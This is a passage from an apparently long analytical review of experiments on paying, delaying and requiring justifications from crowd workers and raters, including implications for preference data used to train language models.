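When the advice was wrong, people who saw it immediately picked the right ingredient to remove only 8% of the time, compared with 27% for people using the three designs and 49% for people who got no advice. The designs also reduced the share who followed the wrong suggestion from 64% to 48%. Buçinca and colleagues pooled the results and found no significant differences among the three designs, so the effect of the 30-second wait alone is unclear.

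Across all the meals, however, the designs made no difference. People using them chose correctly 57% of the time, compared with 56% for people who saw the advice immediately. Since the advice was right for three-quarters of the meals, these averages imply that accuracy on those meals fell from roughly 72% to 67%. The two-weight model predicts this when g falls, if the advice takes the place of a salient feature.

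The benefit may also depend on the person. Among people who said they enjoy effortful thinking, the share who got the whole replacement right when the advice was wrong rose from 2% to 11%. Among the others, it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. People also tended to do better against wrong advice with the interfaces they liked and trusted less, so a developer who let raters choose the one they found most pleasant might end up with the least useful one.

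During the half-minute wait in this task, people could study the meal and form their own view before a suggestion appeared. If a developer instead locks the button under two finished answers, the delay also gives the rater more time to look at their headings and bold type. To let raters form a view before they see the formatting, a developer could show both answers as plain text first and add the formatting after a minute. Raters would still need to see the finished versions before deciding. None of these experiments tried this.

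### What the test questions leave out

The reasoning tests measure a narrow skill. A person can check her answers without outside knowledge, as a rater can with the train pair, yet people still missed almost two of the five questions after the long training. Many preference ratings are more like the aspirin pair. With two condolence messages, there may be no correct choice, and asking for reasons could shift the ratings, as it did for the jam tasters, whose ratings moved away from the experts'.

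Requiring a justification can also work differently for preference ratings than for puzzles. People explaining an answer to the ball puzzle naturally write out the sum, which reveals any error, but a rater can call an essay more thorough without checking anything. The researchers also point out that it is difficult to pay for correct answers when the task is a value judgment, such as a political or religious one.

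Another problem with using these scores to choose an aid for raters is that the tempting answer was wrong in every test question. Someone who simply learned to distrust her first impression would have done well. The training gave people three examples in which the obvious answer was wrong, then reminded them to reconsider. The researchers suggest that the training may have worked because the practice and test problems were of the same kind.

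In the two-weight model, all five questions are like pairs in which the worse answer stands out. Lowering g helps on such pairs, but a test that contains only such pairs can't detect the loss of accuracy on pairs where the better answer stands out. A rater who left training convinced that the long, well-organised answer must be wrong would have replaced one bias with another. To detect this, an experimenter would have to include pairs in which the showy answer is also correct, such as an answer to the train question with headings, bullet points and the correct arrival time of 12:15.

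## Bonuses for crowd workers

In the puzzle experiment, a bonus of up to £1 seemed to help people a little, though the evidence was weak. Developers hire crowd workers for duller jobs, such as checking tables, correcting text and comparing answers. Studies of bonuses for this kind of work got conflicting results, most of which can be explained by how the bonus worked and whether trying harder could improve the result. Good preference ratings are also harder to reward, because developers often have no correct answer to check them against.

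### A prize for the top tenth

For *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) hired 2,784 people through Prolific to check figures from company reports. Each screen showed a table of greenhouse gas emissions and a suggested reading of it, such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI." Scope 1 covers emissions from a company's own operations, Scope 2 the electricity it buys and Scope 3 the rest of its value chain. Workers had to say whether the suggested figure was right. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves to control the mistakes, and experts had already established the correct figures.

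Every worker checked ten tables for £1.95. Just before the start, the researchers offered half of the workers another £0.75 for finishing in the top 10% for accuracy. They also varied two other things independently, which made eight groups. Half of the workers had to enter the correct figure whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong, while the others only had to mark it. The first three suggestions were all correct for half of the workers and all wrong for the other half, to test whether a good or bad first impression of the AI lasted, and it did not. The accuracy scores cover the other seven tables, where four suggestions were wrong and three were correct.

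The bonus didn't meaningfully improve accuracy. Workers who could win it marked slightly more suggestions as wrong, including some that were right. The experiment was large enough to detect a gap of two percentage points between workers who had to enter corrections and those who didn't, so the bonus probably didn't raise accuracy by much more than that.

Beck and colleagues suggest that ability may have limited the workers more than motivation did. Workers caught 82% of misspelt values, such as those with two digits confused, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or scope. They caught only 31% of the mistakes that required them to understand the reporting rules. In another table, the suggestion was right, but workers had to know the difference between two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity to recognize this. Only 21% judged it correctly. Workers can find a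 swapped digit by rechecking a table, but they can't learn the accounting rules that way. Similarly, the Nairobi students did not learn how to solve the mammogram question from having extra time.

The researchers also think that £0.75 may have been too little, or that workers may have doubted they could reach the top 10%. The workers may also have been trying hard already. They spent longer on each screen than the researchers had expected, and some sent messages that suggested they cared about the task for its own sake. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Workers were able to detect misspelt values but still missed almost a fifth of them, so it would help to know whether the bonus improved their detection. Beck and colleagues report the bonus's effect only across all seven tables.

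### Entering the correct figure

Requiring workers to enter a correction had a clearer effect. These workers marked fewer suggestions as wrong, accepting more wrong figures and rejecting fewer right ones. They were slightly more accurate in a simple comparison (68% against 66%), but a regression that adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity, attitudes to AI and time spent showed no difference.

The abstract makes the result look worse. It reports that the requirement reduced engagement and made workers more likely to accept incorrect suggestions, but omits that false alarms fell and accuracy did not suffer. The requirement seems to have made workers more reluctant to mark anything as wrong, without making them worse at telling right figures from wrong ones. Accuracy can rise even when workers flag fewer suggestions. For example, if workers accepted wrong figures two percentage points more often and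 rejected right ones seven points less often, then with four wrong suggestions and three right ones, accuracy would rise by (3 × 7 − 4 × 2) / 7, or about two points.

Whether this is an improvement depends on which mistake is worse. Someone who uses the figures to hold companies to account may care more about the wrong figures that go unnoticed. Beck and colleagues recommend that one group of workers judge the suggestions and another correct them, so that judging a suggestion wrong takes no more work than judging it right. A rating form that requires a written reason for only one of the possible ratings creates the same problem.

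The experiment also found that workers who were sceptical of AI were more accurate, but the mix of right and wrong suggestions affects this finding. A worker who rejected all seven suggestions would have scored 57%, and one who accepted them all would have scored 43%. Distrust therefore helped in this test, as it did in the puzzles where the tempting answer was always wrong, but it might not help with an AI that is usually right.

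### Typos, pictures and accents

Bonuses improved some kinds of work on Mechanical Turk. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) inserted 20 spelling mistakes into an article of 500 to 700 words and paid workers $0.50 to find and correct them. They randomly assigned 1,000 workers to six groups. Some workers could earn another $1 if they found at least 75% of the typos that other workers found. Workers offered this bonus found an average of 1.3 more typos than those offered no bonus.

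A second set of workers received the extra $1 whatever they did, and they also found 1.3 more typos. Ho and colleagues think this happened because ordinary pay on Mechanical Turk already depends partly on quality. If a client rejects bad work, the worker loses the fee and part of her reputation on the site, so a larger fee gives her more to lose. In support of this, workers found 1.5 fewer typos when the researchers guaranteed the basic fee to anyone who found a single typo. Paying for quality was cheaper, however, at an average of $0.97 per worker, compared with $1.50 when everyone got the extra dollar.

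In further experiments on the same task, the researchers varied the target and the size of the bonus:

- **Target.** Asking for 75% of the typos that others found raised the average by 1.2 typos. Asking for 25% raised it by 1.1, though that could be chance. Asking for 100% had no clear effect, perhaps because some workers gave up.
- **Wording.** A target of five typos is almost the same as a target of 25%, since there were 20 typos in all. But workers with the target of five found 1.9 fewer typos than those with the target of 25%, who didn't know how many there were.
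- **Size.** A bonus of five cents had little or no effect. Across all the amounts, each extra dollar went with 1.4 more typos, and the gains became smaller as the bonus grew.

Workers learned from both the guarantee and the target of five how little they had to do. A developer who tells raters they must pass two attention checks may have the same problem.

Ho and colleagues then tried three other tasks. In one, workers looked at 20 pairs of pictures and said whether each pair was identical. A $1 bonus for getting 80% right improved the results more than paying everyone an extra dollar did. Bonuses made no clear difference in the other two tasks, transcribing handwriting and transcribing short clips of heavily accented speech. Workers read 95.2% of the handwritten words correctly without a bonus, so there was little room to improve. They got only 75.4% of the spoken words right, but a $1 bonus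 still did not help, whether the target was 80%, 85% or 90%.

Ho and colleagues explain the pattern by whether a task is "effort-responsive", meaning that people can do it better by trying harder. They used time as a rough measure of effort. Among workers without a bonus, those who spent longer tended to do better on the typos and the pictures, but not on the two kinds of transcription. For example, someone transcribing an unfamiliar accent may play a clip five times and still not make out a word.

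### Size, reach and effort

| Task | Base pay | Bonus | Needed for the bonus | Did slower workers do better? | Effect of the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding typos | $0.50 | $1 | 75% of the typos others found | Yes | 1.3 more typos |
| Comparing pictures | $0.50 | $1 | 80% right | Yes | More right answers |
| Reading handwriting | $0.50 | $1 | 90% of words right | No | None clear |
| Transcribing accented speech | $0.50 | $1 | 80%, 85% or 90% of words right | No | None clear |
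| Checking emissions figures | £1.95 | £0.75 | Top 10% for accuracy | Mixed results | None clear |

The bonus for checking emissions figures was smaller relative to base pay than the bonus for finding typos, and much harder to get. Workers looking for typos received $0.50 plus a possible $1 bonus. Their average payment was $0.97, so about 47% of them must have earned the bonus, which raised average pay by 94%. Only one in ten workers checking emissions figures could win the £0.75 bonus, so it added an average of 7.5 pence to base pay of £1.95, or about 4%. These workers also could not know how well they had to do to finish in the top 10%.

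Effort may not have helped much with the emissions figures either. The time workers spent was almost uncorrelated with their accuracy, though in Beck's regression, which adjusted for other differences, slower workers were more accurate. The experiment's result has so many possible causes that it shows little about what a larger, more attainable bonus would do.

The same considerations help explain older results. When Shaw, Horton and Chen compared 14 incentive schemes in 2011, performance bonuses had little effect, but they added only three cents to a 30-cent fee. *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* (2013) reports that the size of a bonus alone changed neither quality nor effort, although workers did respond when the size changed from one task to the next. Ho and colleagues point out that even the smallest bonus in that experiment was four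 times the fee, and that every worker could earn one. The experiment therefore compared large bonuses with larger ones and could not show how workers would have performed without a bonus.

In 2009, Mason and Watts found that higher pay made workers on Mechanical Turk do more tasks but not do them better. Workers who were paid more also thought their work was worth more, so they were no more motivated than the others. The form of payment mattered more than the amount. A quota, which pays for a completed set of items, produced better work at lower cost than an equivalent piece rate, which pays for each item separately. Ho and colleagues suspect that their own workers responded to higher flat pay because nobody had told them what standard to meet, whereas the instructions in the 2009 experiments may have made this clear. A developer who raises the fee per pair without checking quality could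 get more ratings but not better ones.

Ho and colleagues recommend running a small trial at a flat rate before offering a bonus, to see whether people who take longer do better work. If they don't, a bonus is unlikely to help. The trial is sensible but not conclusive, since slower workers may do better because they are more careful, not because they spend more time. For ratings, the trial also requires a set of pairs with agreed answers.

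Most people recognise a typo once they notice it, so the successful bonuses probably worked by making people look more carefully. A bonus might help a rater who skims long answers in the same way. But nothing in the typo or picture tasks drew workers towards a particular wrong answer. The AI's suggestions in the emissions task did, and the bonus failed there. That failure is hard to interpret, because every worker who checked the tables saw suggestions, and some may have misread the rules on their own.

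### Known-answer questions

The usual way to pay for accuracy is to give raters a bonus for correctly answering questions with known answers, called gold questions. This is easy when the task is to find typos that a researcher has inserted, but harder with preference ratings, because sensible people can disagree. If 55% of careful people prefer answer A, a careful rater chooses A only slightly more often than someone who clicks at random, so a bonus for choosing A would be awarded almost at random.

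Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, recommend known-answer questions on which nearly everyone agrees and which look like all the others. They tested this on Prolific with 90 people, who each chose the safer of two chatbot responses in nine pairs. Two of the pairs were known-answer questions, and people who got both right earned a bonus worth half their base pay. Half of the participants saw known-answer questions that looked ordinary, while the rest saw ones that each included an instruction to choose a particular response.

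With the ordinary-looking questions, people who got both right were 92.2% accurate on the other seven pairs, and people who missed at least one were 81.1% accurate. With the instructions, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%, so the ordinary-looking questions were somewhat better at identifying careful raters. But everyone could earn the bonus, so the experiment doesn't show that the money made anybody more careful. The other seven pairs also had fairly clear answers, unlike many real pairs.

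Liu and colleagues propose finding suitable questions cheaply by using the pairs on which an existing reward model is most certain. In most of the six datasets they examined, the model's choice matched the recorded preference in over 90% of the tenth of pairs it was most certain about. But reward models also favour features that stand out, as Bharadwaj and colleagues found with lists. A set chosen this way could consist mostly of pairs where the better answer is also the showier one, and a rater who judged only by formatting would then earn the bonus. Liu and colleagues say experts can filter the questions afterwards. Those experts could also add pairs like the train question, where the well-formatted answer is wrong.

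One version of their model of raters multiplies the difference between two answers' scores by the rater's commitment, which ranges from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full commitment. If the scores include some credit for length or bold type, greater commitment raises b and g in the same proportion. Such a bonus would then leave the shared bias in place, even if it worked exactly as the theory intends.

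### Checking raters against experts or themselves

A developer can also have experts rate a sample of the ordinary pairs and pay raters for agreeing with the experts. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *How Humans Help LLMs* that this is inefficient because experts have preferences too. If careful people split 70–30 on certain pairs, and the rater and the expert are both random draws from that population, they will agree on 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%, of those pairs. Someone who clicks at random will agree with the expert on 50%. The developer would need to check roughly 150 such pairs to clearly distinguish this eight-point difference from chance.

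One proposal is to check whether raters give the same answer when they judge the same pair again. This allows for differences in taste but, like any test of consistency, it can't detect a bias that the raters share.

Liu, Wang and colleagues also compare two forms of bonus. One pays the whole bonus to raters who reach a pass mark and nothing to the rest, and the other rises steadily with measured quality. They calculate how far each falls short of the ideal in which the developer can observe quality directly. With n checks, the shortfall is proportional to 1/√(n log n) for the pass mark and to 1/n for the steady bonus. Going from 25 checks to 100 therefore reduces the first by a factor of about 2.4 and the second by a factor of four. More checking helps the pass mark less because a rater who faces many checks can predict whether she will pass, so she can relax until she is only just above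 the mark. These results assume that raters weigh money against effort quite precisely, which real crowd workers may not do.

Neither method suits ratings from a chatbot's own users, who write their own questions and don't have to judge anything twice. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, suggest showing these users one answer from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. If attentive people prefer the stronger model's answer 70% of the time, a user who chooses it 60% of the time looks half attentive, and one who chooses it 50% of the time seems to be clicking at random. The developer can then discard the careless users' ratings. But if the stronger model also writes longer or better-formatted answers, a user who chooses by appearance will look attentive.

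### Paying raters to agree

When no correct answer is known, a developer can pay raters for giving the same answer as somebody else. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, traces this idea to a 2004 computer game in which two strangers saw the same picture and scored when they typed the same label. This method is cheap and easy to explain, but it discourages people from using knowledge that others lack. In Lehmann's example, a player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to type "lynx", because her partner probably won't know the species.

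The same thing can happen with the aspirin pair. Suppose a rater prefers the short answer, which gives the correct warning about ibuprofen, but expects 70% of other raters to choose the long one with headings. If the developer pays ten pence for matching another rater picked at random, she can expect seven pence for choosing the long answer and three for choosing the short one, so she loses four pence on average by being honest. The bonus therefore encourages her to choose the answer she thinks most other raters prefer, even when she disagrees with them.

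Suppose that 40% of raters privately prefer the short answer, and half of them choose the long one to earn the bonus. The long answer's share rises from 60% to 80%, and the gap between the two answers' scores in a reward model grows from ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, to ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. Raters now agree more often, so the developer may conclude that the bonus has improved the ratings.

### Peer prediction

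Peer prediction schemes still pay a person according to other people's answers, but try to make honesty the most profitable choice. One simple version pays more for matching another rater on a usually rare answer. Suppose raters choose the short answer in 20% of similar pairs. The developer pays 1/0.2, or 5 pence, for a match on the short answer and 1/0.8, or 1.25 pence, for a match on the long one. A rater who prefers the short answer takes this as a sign that others may too, so she expects 30% of them to choose it. She can then expect to earn 1.5 pence for choosing the short answer and about 0.9 for the long one. A rater who prefers the long answer might expect only 15% to choose the short one, which gives her about 1.1 pence for the long answer and 0.75 for the short one, so both raters expect to earn more by answering honestly.

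The calculation holds only if the other raters are honest. If they always pick the long answer, a rater who picks the short one earns nothing. Lehmann cites a 2014 experiment on peer prediction in which workers coordinated on untruthful answers.

Two recent proposals adapt peer prediction to comparisons. *Carrot and Stick* (2024) pays a rater a bonus or deducts a penalty based on her choice and two other people's choices. It relies on preferences being roughly transitive, meaning that people who prefer A to B and B to C are likely to prefer A to C. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (2026) has raters rank several items and pays them according to how many pairs they put in the same order as another rater. For example, if two people rank three answers and disagree about one pair, they agree on the other two, so Kendall's tau, the usual measure of agreement, is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33.

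Both proposals were tested on existing preferences for kinds of sushi, and the first also on music data, so the tests can't show how raters would respond to the payments. Length is also a problem for both in principle, because it is transitive. If A is longer than B and B is longer than C, A is longer than C, so raters who all favour longer answers produce the kind of consistent pattern that these schemes reward. *Ordinal Agreement* proves its strongest guarantee for the case where raters can't coordinate on some outside ordering of the items. Length looks like such an ordering, because every rater can see it.

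### The Bayesian truth serum

The economist Dražen Prelec proposed the best-known scheme, the Bayesian truth serum, in 2004. Each rater gives her own choice and also predicts what share of the other raters will make each choice. The scheme then rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. An answer's score is

ln(share of raters who chose it / share that raters predicted)

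where the predicted share is a type of average, the geometric mean, of everyone's predictions.

Suppose the raters predict that 30% will choose the short answer, but 40% do. The short answer earns ln(0.4/0.3), or 0.29, and the long one earns ln(0.6/0.7), or −0.15. The short answer pays better even though fewer raters chose it. Raters can expect to earn more by answering honestly, for a similar reason as in peer prediction. People who hold an opinion usually think it is more common than other people do, so a rater who prefers the short answer should expect the others to underestimate its support.

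A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions, so that raters have a reason to make them carefully. In the usual form, it multiplies each answer's actual share by the logarithm of the predicted share over the actual one, then adds up the results. A rater who predicted 30% and 70% scores

0.4 × ln(0.3/0.4) + 0.6 × ln(0.7/0.6) = −0.02

while a perfect prediction scores zero. If she chose the short answer and both parts count equally, her total is 0.27.

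The truth serum helps with salience distortion when some raters see past the formatting and people expect most raters to be swayed by it. It can make the distortion worse when nobody foresees the formatting's influence. If raters expect an even split and 60% choose the long answer, that answer scores ln(0.6/0.5), or 0.18, and the short one scores ln(0.4/0.5), or −0.22. The scheme also rewards honest opinions even when they are wrong, so a rater who sincerely believes that the long answer about ibuprofen is right has no reason to change her choice.

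### What happens with real workers

In a 2011 experiment, Shaw, Horton and Chen hired people online for a content-analysis task, which involved answering questions about material the workers had looked at. Four of the pay schemes varied whether the bonus depended on accuracy or on agreement with other workers, and whether the instructions described it as a reward for good work or a punishment for bad work. According to Ho and colleagues, of these four, only the punishment for disagreeing with others clearly beat the comparison group. The same sum described as a reward for agreeing had no clear effect.

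Shaw, Horton and Chen concluded more generally that workers were more accurate when a scheme combined money with a reason to think about how their peers would respond. Both the punishment for disagreement and the prediction that the truth serum requires fit that description. This result is compatible with the argument about the lynx, because trying to match other people is a good reason to look carefully only if most people who do so will find the same right answer. If most people will be misled by the headings, it is a good reason to choose the headings. The benefit appeared in only a few of the many schemes the researchers compared, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

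Lehmann reviewed more than 25 mechanisms of this kind and concluded that researchers and companies should not adopt them yet. Evidence that they work is sparse and weak, mainly because people find them hard to understand. A rater who doesn't see how her answer affects her pay can't respond to the incentive, even if honesty provably pays best. She may believe an assurance that it does, but then the developer might get the same effect by giving the assurance without the mechanism.

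Lehmann reports better results for a simpler approach, in which people predict the answers of a group they trust to be well informed. In a 2021 experiment, 1,284 people recruited through Prolific made ten forecasts. Some had no incentive to be accurate. Others learned that they would earn most by predicting the answers of "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. The second group's forecasts were significantly more accurate.

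A developer could adapt this by asking raters to predict which answer a panel of pharmacists would choose after checking the facts, and paying them for correct predictions. The rater who half remembers a warning about ibuprofen would then have reason to choose the short answer, because she would expect pharmacists to know about the warning even if other raters didn't. Lehmann notes that a bonus can encourage honesty even when an answer might not be checked, so the pharmacists could rate only a random sample of pairs, as long as raters couldn't tell which pairs were in it. However, participants in the forecasting experiment did not compare pieces of text, and the scheme would reproduce any preference the experts had for long answers.

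## Justifications in crowdsourced relevance judging

Most bonus schemes need a correct answer or other people's answers to decide whom to pay, but a required justification can be used without either. McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016), in *Why Is That Relevant?*, tested a strict form on Mechanical Turk. Workers had to copy out the passage that supported their rating rather than explain the rating in their own words.

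### Copying out the evidence

The workers rated web pages as "definitely not", "probably not", "probably" or "definitely" relevant to a search. The researchers also asked them to copy two or three sentences from the page that had helped them decide, or to give a fixed phrase if nothing in the text had helped. Workers used the fixed phrase about 10% of the time. In an example from a pilot study, someone wants to adopt a dog, and the page belongs to an animal sanctuary. One worker rated it "probably not relevant" and copied out "Rooterville Sanctuary. For adoption: pets, pig, pigs, piggy, piggies, pork."

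In the main experiment, five workers judged each of 700 pages without supplying a quotation, and five judged each page and supplied one. A third version added reviewers, which brought the total to 10,500 judgments. The researchers compared the ratings with labels from 2009, when experts had labeled 54% of the pages relevant. Some pages might have changed since then, so one researcher judged 200 pages again without seeing the labels and agreed with the experts on 95% of them.

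Single workers agreed with the experts 65% of the time without a quotation and 80% with one. *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2020), a longer account of the same experiment, also reports that a majority vote of five workers was right 84% of the time without quotations and 92% with them. The researchers ignored the content of the quotations in these comparisons, so any benefit came from workers having to supply them.

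The exact sizes should be treated with some caution. If five workers each had a 65% chance of being right and made independent mistakes, a simple majority would be right about 76% of the time, not 84%. The workers voted using the four-point scale, which may explain part of the difference.

Quotations raised accuracy by 15 points for single workers but by only 8 for majority votes, so much of the benefit was probably a reduction in random error, which voting also reduces. The remaining 8 points could come from fewer shared mistakes, or from a reduction in random error that five votes had not yet removed, since accuracy without quotations was still rising with the fifth judgment. The experiment did not measure salience distortion, because it did not test whether changing an irrelevant feature of the pages changed the ratings.

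### Time, pay and who stayed

The quotation task took longer at first, but the difference almost disappeared with practice. Workers who completed at least 20 tasks averaged 29 seconds per page with a quotation and 27 without. McDonnell and colleagues suggest that people already look for evidence when they judge a page, so copying it out adds little time. In a 2007 study, though, highlighting the words that supported a judgment of a film review roughly doubled the time.

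The two-second difference applies only to practised workers, who were about 8% of the roughly 415 people who did each version and supplied about half of the judgments. The other half came from people who were still learning the task or left before finishing 20 pages. A developer who hires a new crowd for every batch would face the slow start each time.

Workers earned five cents per judgment, or roughly $6 an hour for practised workers. In the pilot study, Kutlu and colleagues had paid ten cents for the version with quotations, but they dropped the extra pay after seeing how quickly people sped up. They acknowledge that equal pay may have led some workers to avoid, abandon or rush the longer task, but they give no dropout rate.

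Dropout alone could raise accuracy a great deal. Suppose half of the workers are right 80% of the time and the other half guess, so they are right 50% of the time. Their average accuracy is 65%. If requiring a quotation drives away all the guessers, accuracy rises to 80% even though nobody reads more carefully.

Kutlu and colleagues checked one version of this explanation, that the quotation task attracted more experienced workers. Some of the data had been lost, and in the 43% they could use, experienced workers made about three-quarters of the judgments in both versions of the task. Accuracy was higher with quotations both among these workers (78.5% versus 63%) and among the rest (74.7% versus 61.5%). Experience therefore doesn't explain the gain, but careless workers in each group may still have left. Losing them is useful in itself to a developer who recruits through an open call, but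 this effect wouldn't help with a fixed team of contractors who have to stay and do the task.

### A second worker checks the first

In the two-stage version, one worker rated the page and copied out a passage. A reviewer then saw the page, the rating and the passage, all attributed to someone called Tom. The reviewer either agreed or gave a new rating, and explained why in a few words. Four reviewers judged each page separately, at five cents each.

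McDonnell and colleagues claim that a single review matches five ordinary judgments. One worker plus one reviewer scored 85% when choosing between relevant and not relevant. Five ordinary judgments scored 84% by majority vote and 86% with a method that gives more weight to workers who usually agree with others. The claim is fair, but five judgments without quotations are a weak baseline. The table shows the alternatives a developer could have bought.

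| Judgments of each page | Pay per page | Agreed with experts |
|---|---|---|
| One, no quotation | 5 cents | 65% |
| One with a quotation | 5 cents | 80% |
| One with a quotation, one review | 10 cents | 85% |
| Three with quotations | 15 cents | nearly 90% |
| Five, no quotations | 25 cents | 84–86% |
| Five with quotations | 25 cents | 92% |
| One with a quotation, four reviews | 25 cents | 96% |

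Two votes can only agree or tie, so a second quotation judgment adds almost nothing to the first, and a second payment is better spent on a review. A developer who can pay for three judgments could skip the review and still get better results than from one worker and one reviewer.

Kutlu and colleagues also report that reviewers corrected 82% of the first workers' errors and introduced none. The first workers were right on 78% of the pages, so these corrections would raise accuracy to 96%, which is the score with four reviewers, not one. The figures may describe the combined verdict of all four. Or individual reviewers may have been that accurate, and the rule for ties, which counted a page as not relevant when a worker and a single reviewer disagreed, may have discarded many of their corrections. In another pilot example, a worker marked a page "definitely not relevant" while quoting its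 appeal for people to adopt rescue dogs. The reviewer noticed the contradiction and changed the rating, but under this rule the page would still have counted as not relevant.

Reviewers evidently did not just follow Tom, or they would have been right only as often as the first workers. They may still have followed him on some pages where he was wrong. They agreed with one another more than workers who judged independently did, but this is weak evidence of quality because all four had seen the same rating and passage. Kutlu and colleagues add that reviewers who saw Tom's ratings on many pages may have formed an opinion of his reliability, although "Tom" was really many different people. An experimenter could measure how much reviewers follow him by showing some of them the passage without the rating, and others a wrong rating with a plausible passage.

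### Reading the other side

Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues (2016), in *MicroTalk*, had workers exchange arguments instead. Workers read a sentence and decided whether it implied that a named person had lived in a named place. The rules were not obvious. For example, holding national office in a country counted as living there, but working in a city didn't. After answering, workers explained their reasoning in a text box, then read an argument for the opposite answer and could change their own.

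Workers who only answered were right 59% of the time. Those who also had to justify and reconsider their answers were right 66% of the time at first and 71% after seeing a counterargument. They gave each first answer before writing the reason, so the seven-point gain in first answers may have come from knowing they would have to explain themselves.

Several features of the experiment other than the justifications could have raised the second group's scores. Workers in that group could earn five cents for a good argument and another five for a correct final answer, so the comparison can't separate the effect of justification from that of the bonus. Dropout was similar in the two groups, but Drapeau and colleagues could not rule out that different kinds of people stayed in each. The correct answer was also "yes" for every test sentence, so anything that made workers more willing to say yes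 would have raised their scores, even if they understood the sentences no better.

Persuasive arguments did not help workers distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Workers changed their answers 46% of the time when the researchers wrote the counterarguments, compared with 20% when other workers wrote them, but the share of changes that led to the correct answer was about the same. In an early prototype, almost as many people abandoned correct answers after reading bad arguments as adopted them after reading good ones.

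Drapeau and colleagues dealt with this by selecting workers whose explanations had a high reading level, as measured by a formula based on sentence and word length. The selected workers were hardly better than others on their first answers, but reached 78% after reconsidering. The researchers chose this filter after trying others, including law-school admission questions, so it may not work as well on a new task.

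With these workers, Drapeau and colleagues' complete procedure reached 84%, compared with 58% for a simple majority vote at the same cost and 64% for a vote weighted by workers' estimated reliability. Kutlu and colleagues describe this result in reverse, as showing that extra judgments are the better use of a fixed budget. Drapeau and colleagues had deliberately picked sentences that earlier workers found very hard. Most people made the same mistake on many of them, and hiring more than three or four people to vote barely helped. This is better evidence than the web pages provide that a justification procedure can reduce shared mistakes, though the procedure includes a counterargument and a selected crowd as well as a written reason.

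Live conversation may work even better. In *Cicero*, Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2019) had workers discuss their answers in real time and reported a 16.7-point gain in individual accuracy on the same kind of task, compared with 6.8 points for earlier argument systems. But this requires someone to be available to talk whenever a worker disagrees.

For the aspirin pair, a counterargument could give a rater knowledge she lacks. If she chose the long answer, she might read a note from someone who knows that ibuprofen can interfere with aspirin. But she might equally have chosen the short answer and then read a fluent defence of the long one that could mislead her.

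### Why a quotation may work better than a reason

Asking workers for free-form reasons alone has had mixed results. It improved accuracy in the first step of MicroTalk, but Kutlu and colleagues cite a 2017 image-labelling experiment in which asking workers to justify their answers did not. No experiment here randomly assigned people doing the same task to give either a quotation or an explanation, so the case for quotations rests partly on reasoning about how the two requests work.

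To copy out a passage, a worker has to go back to the page and find one. A worker who clicked at random must find text that makes the answer plausible, which may take as long as judging the page honestly. A free-form comment such as "this page is useful" fits almost any page. Earlier attempts to require free-form comments led many workers to type unhelpful text that researchers could not easily filter out.

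A quotation is also easy to check. A program can confirm that the copied text appears on the page and measure its length. A reviewer still has to judge whether the passage supports the rating, but this is faster than reading the whole page. The researchers did not use the quotations in the main comparison, so workers may have become more careful because they expected a check, because they had to search for a passage, or both.

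The form of the quotation matters too. McDonnell and colleagues chose not to ask for keywords because this might have encouraged a salience distortion, with workers calling a page relevant whenever it contained a word from the search. When workers had no guidance on length, they tended to copy too little to show what they were thinking.

### When the distraction is easy to quote

This method suits relevance judgments because they ask whether a page contains something, and one good passage is nearly enough to answer that. It suits preference judgments less well, since no single passage proves that one answer is better than another. In the train pair, a rater who prefers answer B can accurately quote its advice on adding hours and minutes, which makes the answer look helpful even though its arrival time is wrong.

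Headings, bold conclusions and confident sentences are also the easiest passages to find, so raters who want to finish quickly may quote them as evidence. Requiring a quotation could then increase g, the weight on salience, while making the ratings look better supported.

Comparing quotations across raters may not reveal the problem. McDonnell and colleagues, who expected workers to settle on one of the first plausible passages in a page, tried discarding judgments whose passages overlapped little with those of other workers. The accuracy of five quotation judgments rose from 92% to 96%. But if most raters quote the same bold sentence in the long answer about ibuprofen, this filter would discard the judgment of a rater who quoted the warning in the short answer. The benefit is uncertain even for web pages. *Crowd vs. Expert* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up with roughly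 25,000 judgments, found that such filtering lowered accuracy.

A rater can't quote something that is missing, either. A passage about dogs for adoption shows that a page is relevant, but no single passage shows that a whole page is irrelevant. One worker, asked about a radio station, quoted a description of Adobe Flash Player, and others wrote "N/A". The researchers considered asking for quotations only with "relevant" ratings, but this would have made "not relevant" the easier answer, and workers might have chosen it for that reason. Raters of chatbot answers have the same difficulty when the main fault is an omission, such as advice on painkillers that never mentions the aspirin. When the choice is a matter of taste, as with the posters, a reason that the rater can quote may not be the real reason for the choice.

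The passage that workers quote can come from a source other than the text they are judging. In experiments on crowd fact-checking, workers judged whether public statements were true and found a web page as evidence. *Can the Crowd Judge Truthfulness?* (2021) reports that 54% of their justifications contained text copied from that page, and that judgments with copied text tended to have smaller errors. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) describes a similar pattern but notes that the differences were small. Careful workers may be more likely to quote, so neither result shows that copying improved accuracy.

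An outside source would still suit the aspirin pair better than a passage from either answer. If the rater copies "the two drugs do not affect each other" from the long answer, she has found the decisive claim but has no way to check it. The relevant line from a medicine leaflet would let her check it. However, finding that line will take her longer than the 29 seconds a practised worker needed to judge a web page, and she has little reason to look for it when she is paid a flat fee per pair.

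## Preference data for language models

No available experiment seems to have randomly assigned raters of chatbot answers to work with or without a bonus, a delay or a required justification, and then compared the quality of their ratings. One may exist in an obscure publication or inside a company, but the closest studies all lack this comparison. Liu and colleagues, for instance, offered all their raters a bonus, and Bharadwaj and colleagues asked every rater for a written reason.

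### A small bonus and more time

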